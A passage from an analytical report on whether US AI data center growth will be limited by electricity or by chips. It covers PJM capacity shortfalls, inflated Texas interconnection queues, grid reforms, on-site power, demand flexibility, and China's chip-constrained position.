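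The outlook varies by region and has improved in places. In the central United States, the grid operator MISO now expects new generation to outpace demand growth, according to Utility Dive. NERC also found in its assessment for the coming winter that resources had improved, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026). Parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short in extreme weather because of limits on gas pipelines and power lines.

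PJM has the clearest shortage. It holds auctions to pay power plants to commit to being available in a future year, and it aims to buy enough capacity to limit shortages to one event in ten years. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for 2028/29 had left it 6,831 MW short of that standard, even though the price reached the legal cap. The previous auction fell 6,517 MW short, which PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes to a surge in data center demand combined with supply-chain problems. Before these two auctions, PJM as a whole had never missed its target.

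A shortfall does not make blackouts certain. PJM will still have a reserve margin of 14.7% in 2028/29, though its target for the year before was 20%. The slow growth in supply is more worrying. The July auction brought in only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, about half of what the computers at the New Carlisle data center can draw. PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). It has asked federal regulators to approve a special auction to buy more capacity.

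Some analysts think PJM's own methods make the problem look worse than it is. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own model of the grid, and they share their method only with subscribers. Still, the shortfall is only about 4% of the capacity PJM wanted, so a demand forecast 4% or 5% too high could account for all of it.

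### How much of the demand is real?

Nobody expects all the data centers in the queues to be built, and in Texas the requests far exceed likely demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid, which set a demand record of 91.1 GW in July 2026. In October 2025, ERCOT had requests from data centers for 143.5 GW. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that requests from large users totaled about 474 GW by August 2026. That is more than RAND's forecast of AI's worldwide power demand in 2030, which was the highest of the forecasts.

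*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), one of the early sceptical papers, compared news reports of "explosive" growth with data on actual electricity use. Sceptics argue that utilities include duplicate and speculative requests in their forecasts and so count the same data center several times. Some people in the power industry agree. James Burke, who runs the power producer Vistra, said that developers' speculation had inflated the queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

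ERCOT's forecast of peak demand could be far too high. It predicted a peak of 209 GW by 2030, while the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects 119 GW, according to Latitude Media's *Is the Texas grid overestimating load growth?*. To reach 209 GW, the Texas peak would have to grow by about 23% a year from its 2026 level, but it has grown by only about 3% a year since 2024. Ascend's forecast is much easier to believe because it requires growth of about 7% a year.

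Planners reply that underestimating demand is also dangerous. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) explains that customers pay for plants and lines they don't need if forecasts are too high, but the risk of blackouts rises if forecasts are too low. A data center can also take less time to build than a power line, so planners who wait for proof of demand may be years late.

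Planners have also started to filter the requests. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new data center connections and ordered an audit of every request. Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community or risk losing access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The pause also hurts genuine projects. The research firm BNEF warned that it could delay 49.8 GW of data centers (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

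Early results from the Dallas utility Oncor give both sides some support. Nexithon Technologies reports that Oncor had requests for 293 GW from data centers and put forward only 45 GW of large loads for ERCOT's new review. This suggests most of the requests were too speculative to plan for. But 45 GW is more than Oncor's record peak demand of 33.3 GW, and 10 GW of the 45 is already connected. ERCOT's classification of these projects depends on the audit, due in December 2026.

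The sceptics are probably right that the connection queues and some official forecasts greatly overstate demand, but power could still be scarce. The forecasts based on chips and on the IEA's energy data do not depend on connection requests, and they still project tens of gigawatts of new demand in the United States. Speculative requests also make it harder for real projects to connect, because grid operators have to spend time on both.

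### What faster connections could add

Federal regulators are trying to speed up connections but have not yet imposed a common rule. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for large users. It told them to address how they study new connections, who pays for upgrades, and what service they offer to users that generate their own power or can cut their demand. The orders do not cover ERCOT. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders themselves change no operator's rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

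PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. In October FERC rejected most of that plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study large users and power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would shorten the paperwork considerably, but utilities would still need time to build the upgrades.

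RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that a broader set of reforms could add 92 to 297 GW. The reforms would remove 17 barriers to new power, which RAND selected from 66 because federal policymakers could plausibly help to remove them by 2030. Even the low estimate is more than the 82 GW that RAND expects from current plans.

Faster connections could add the most capacity, at 65 to 130 GW. One method is to let a new plant share the connection of an existing plant that rarely uses all of it. Quicker permits could add 16 to 54 GW. Better use of existing power lines could add up to about 7 GW, for example by adjusting each line's limit to the weather. Backup generators and other on-site power could provide 11 to 106 GW when the grid is under strain. That range is wide because it depends on how many data centers take part and whether air-quality rules let their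 generators run.

The total is the sum of the four ranges, so the high figure requires every reform to reach its full potential by 2030. RAND warns that the reforms depend on one another, since a faster permit helps little if the plant then waits years to connect. The low figure is more plausible, and 65 GW of it comes from faster connections. Sharing existing connections looks especially promising for 2030 because it lets new plants skip much of the usual wait.

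## Will electricity or chips run out first?

Waits for electricity already delay some data centers in the United States, but shortages of chips and memory probably do more to limit the world's total computing. Electricity could become the bigger limit around 2027, when each year's new AI chips may start to need more power than the US grid adds that year.

### Epoch AI's comparison from 2024

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, compared the two limits. It estimated that if the computing used for training kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training run by 2030 would take 5,000 times as much computing as Meta's Llama 3 405B, which needed 27 MW. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed 24-fold,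 to about 6 GW.

Epoch thought a single site could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. For a training run split among sites, it assumed US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other internet and cloud services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most power might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, for one training run. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, Epoch gave a range of 2 to 45 GW.

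Epoch estimated that manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for training. Those chips could complete a run 4.5 times as large as the 6 GW one, so at the same conversion rate they would need about 27 GW, over three times the 8 GW available. Epoch concluded that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. But its range for chips ran from 20 million to 400 million, and 20 million chips would need only about 3 GW, so chips could have run out first.

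Only part of this applies to AI workers. A limit on one site, or on one company's largest training run, matters little for inference, because companies can spread it over many sites. The estimate of 30 GW for all US AI does apply, but it now looks too low, since the country probably had half of that by the end of 2025. Epoch also compared American power with chip factories that supply the whole world. Agents can serve American customers from abroad, so a shortage of power in the United States would not necessarily leave the chips unused.

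### The case that power is the tighter limit

In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that electricity was already the binding constraint on American computing. Its evidence was how data center developers choose sites. They care most about "speed-to-power", the time it takes to get electricity, and less about the price of electricity, the land or even access to the best chips. In Northern Virginia, the wait for power had reached as much as seven years.

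CSIS also explains how the US could run short of electricity despite adding 172 GW of generating capacity since 2010. Wind and solar farms replaced many coal plants, but they are less dependable when the grid is under strain. For those hours, PJM counts on only 34% of an onshore wind farm's full output and 13% of a solar farm's, compared with 84% of a coal plant's. By that measure, US capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. This caused little trouble until demand began to rise.

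According to CSIS, the big cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned. In a joint interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, and added, "that is my problem today." He lacked "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, and part of his complaint was about slow construction.

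*Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) describes two empty data centers in Santa Clara, California, each designed for 48 MW. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure sought approval for the other in 2021. The city's utility did not expect to finish the necessary upgrade until 2028. These buildings are poor evidence of idle chips, because Digital Realty spends only 20% to 25% of the construction cost on a shell before fitting it out, and the servers come later. The two sites together would also have added less than 1% to US AI capacity at the time.

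A national forecast supports the case better. In *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) track about 40,000 power generators for SemiAnalysis. They expect the grid to gain barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, and 21 GW of new data centers to open in 2026. They expect the grid's spare capacity, after peak demand and required reserves, to fall below zero by 2027. They also find that utilities often miss their own dates. A developer promised 500 MW for 2027 may later hear that it will arrive in 2029.

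### Power is cheap next to chips

Epoch AI has since become less worried about power. Its December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, by Ho, Edelman, You and Denain, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Electricity is a small share of the cost of AI, which is a major reason to agree.

The investment firm Bernstein estimated that a 1 GW data center costs about $35 billion to build (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025) and about $1.3 billion a year to power (*Why Nvidia is worth $5 trillion*, 2025). Spreading the construction cost over five years gives $7 billion a year, or $8.3 billion with power. If the price of electricity doubled, the total would rise by about 16%, to $9.6 billion a year.

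Bernstein's estimate of $1.3 billion a year for power may be too high. A site that drew a full gigawatt all year would have to pay about 15 cents per kWh to reach that figure. Epoch AI's cost model uses 8.34 cents, based on industrial prices in the states where developers build data centers. It also assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, with another 14% for cooling and other overhead. Those inputs imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion a year, out of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion.

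Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a cost estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. It also puts the power bill at $1.3 billion and the hardware's yearly loss in value at six times that.

| Estimate for a 1 GW site | Yearly cost without power | Yearly power bill | Rise in total if the power price doubles |
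|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, with five-year depreciation | $7.0 billion | $1.3 billion | 16% |
| Foxconn, hardware and power only | $7.8 billion | $1.3 billion | 14% |
| Epoch AI | $7.9 billion | $0.6 billion | 7% |

Waiting for power costs far more than paying high electricity prices. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt. At $20 billion, a one-gigawatt site would earn $11.7 billion more than Bernstein's estimate of its yearly cost, before research and other expenses. Opening one year sooner would therefore pay for nine years of doubled electricity prices. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found, using a financial model of data centers, that time to power matters most and that energy costs and tax incentives are secondary.

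Whether a company can open sooner by paying more depends on the alternatives to an ordinary grid connection.

### Building power on site

Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in Memphis in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. CSIS notes that xAI rented portable generators, whose electricity costs much more than a large gas plant's. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

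Supplying 50 GW would take more than 350 projects of that size, and large turbines are scarce. Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for one at three to four years, compared with about 18 months in the past. Data center developers have turned to smaller engines and fuel cells instead. Ontiveros and colleagues say this has proved far easier than many people feared, and they expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Most of the projects behind that forecast have yet to start running.

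On-site power also has to be reliable without help from other plants. Data centers have traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which would require a lot of spare equipment at an isolated site. AI companies have begun to accept lower reliability. Many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99%, which allows nearly 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. In Texas, a site can also combine on-site and grid power. For example, a 1,000 MW data center might take no more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest.

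Solar farms are quick to build, but they do little to supply a load that runs all night. The United States added a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, according to CSIS. PJM would count 13% of that, or about 4 GW, as dependable capacity. Batteries can store some of the output for the evening, but a 1 GW site would need 14 GWh of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night, three and a half times what a 1 GW four-hour battery holds. It would also need enough extra panels to charge the batteries on short winter days. Companies therefore often pair solar with gas, as Meta plans to do for a 2 GW site in Louisiana.

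### Using less power in the busiest hours

Data centers could also connect without waiting for new power plants if they used less electricity when the grid was busiest. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, or about as much electricity as they would use in 22 hours at full power. In practice, they would make partial cuts more often, lasting 1.7 hours on average.

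This is consistent with the forecast that spare capacity will run out by 2027, because the forecast is about the busiest hours and the Duke estimate is about all other hours. But the Duke team compared demand with each region's generating capacity, so a data center would still need power lines and transformers that could serve it.

Leaving chips idle for 0.25% of the year would waste about $21 million of the $8.5 billion yearly cost in Epoch's model, a small price for opening a year or two sooner. The arrangement also suits AI workers whose tasks can wait. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* that the only downside would be slower and less reliable AI services during peak demand.

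Data center contracts are one obstacle. The most common industry standard allows only 1.6 hours of downtime a year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*. An operator could cover the cuts with batteries, or with generators that add to local pollution. Ontiveros and colleagues think flexibility could free up tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption. Texas already has rules, in effect since July 2026, that allow ERCOT to connect a flexible site at its full size and then cut the site's power use when lines are overloaded, until the utility finishes the upgrades.

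### China has the opposite shortage

China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. It added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States, according to *AI's Bottleneck Is Power*. Much of that was wind and solar, so dependable capacity grew by less. Even so, the electricity expert David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that power isn't a concern for Chinese data centers. On average, China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's total annual consumption.

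At one of China's largest AI sites, this power supports relatively little computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips and 170 MW to run its computing equipment. In November 2026, Epoch put that capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis. Horinger has about 18% as much power as Colossus 2, so Huawei's chips need roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing. Epoch expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 but its computing capacity to grow by only about 75%.

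Cheap electricity can compensate for inefficient chips, but Huawei can't make enough chips. It is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

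Imports would make a much larger difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centers are also much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, even though Chinese electricity is cheaper.

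### Are chips still scarce?

Chipmakers are expanding quickly but still can't meet demand. In 2024, Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as bottlenecks. *Ten things I'm thinking about AI part 2* (2025) reports that SK Hynix, a leading supplier, had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026, and that Nvidia had a $500 billion order backlog. It argues that energy is still the more important limit in the United States. But the IEA expects the memory shortage to last through at least 2027, which suggests that chips will stay scarce too.

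Chip sales have kept growing despite scarcity. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is weak and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's chips are growing faster. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second quarter. At 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that quarter's shipments alone would need 2 to 3 gigawatts.

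### A late site or a limit on the total?

Delays at individual sites don't necessarily stop total capacity from growing. Suppose AI companies double their computing every year, but every new site opens six months late. At any moment they would have about 71% of the computing they had planned, and the total would still double each year. If every site were three years late, they would have an eighth of what they had planned. A company that expects the delay can avoid some of this loss by applying for power earlier, but planning can't raise total capacity above a fixed ceiling.

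US data center construction in 2026 looks more like a series of delays. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for the year faced delays or cancellations, and attributes this to shortages of electrical equipment. Ontiveros and colleagues, who count 21 GW planned, consider headlines about delays overblown. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites of at least a gigawatt, each run by a different company, were due to open during the year. High chip sales also suggest that buyers don't expect chips to sit unpowered for years. If they did, they would probably order fewer, because newer models quickly make old stock less valuable. Still, companies order chips well in advance, so sales could stay high for some time after power ran short.

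The same sales figures allow a rough estimate of when power could become a limit in the United States. If computing sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt improves by 40%, each year's new chips will need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. At that rate, starting from the 30 GW needed by all chips sold through 2025, new chips would need about 24 GW worldwide in 2026 and 42 GW in 2027. If half of that demand were in the United States, it would be 12 GW and then 21 GW, while the US grid gains 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all its users.

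From 2027, a growing share of new chips would have to run on on-site power, flexible connections, and electricity freed up by retiring old chips. If those sources fell short, electricity rather than chips would limit the number of AI workers in the United States. It would cap the number worldwide only if countries with spare electricity also ran short.
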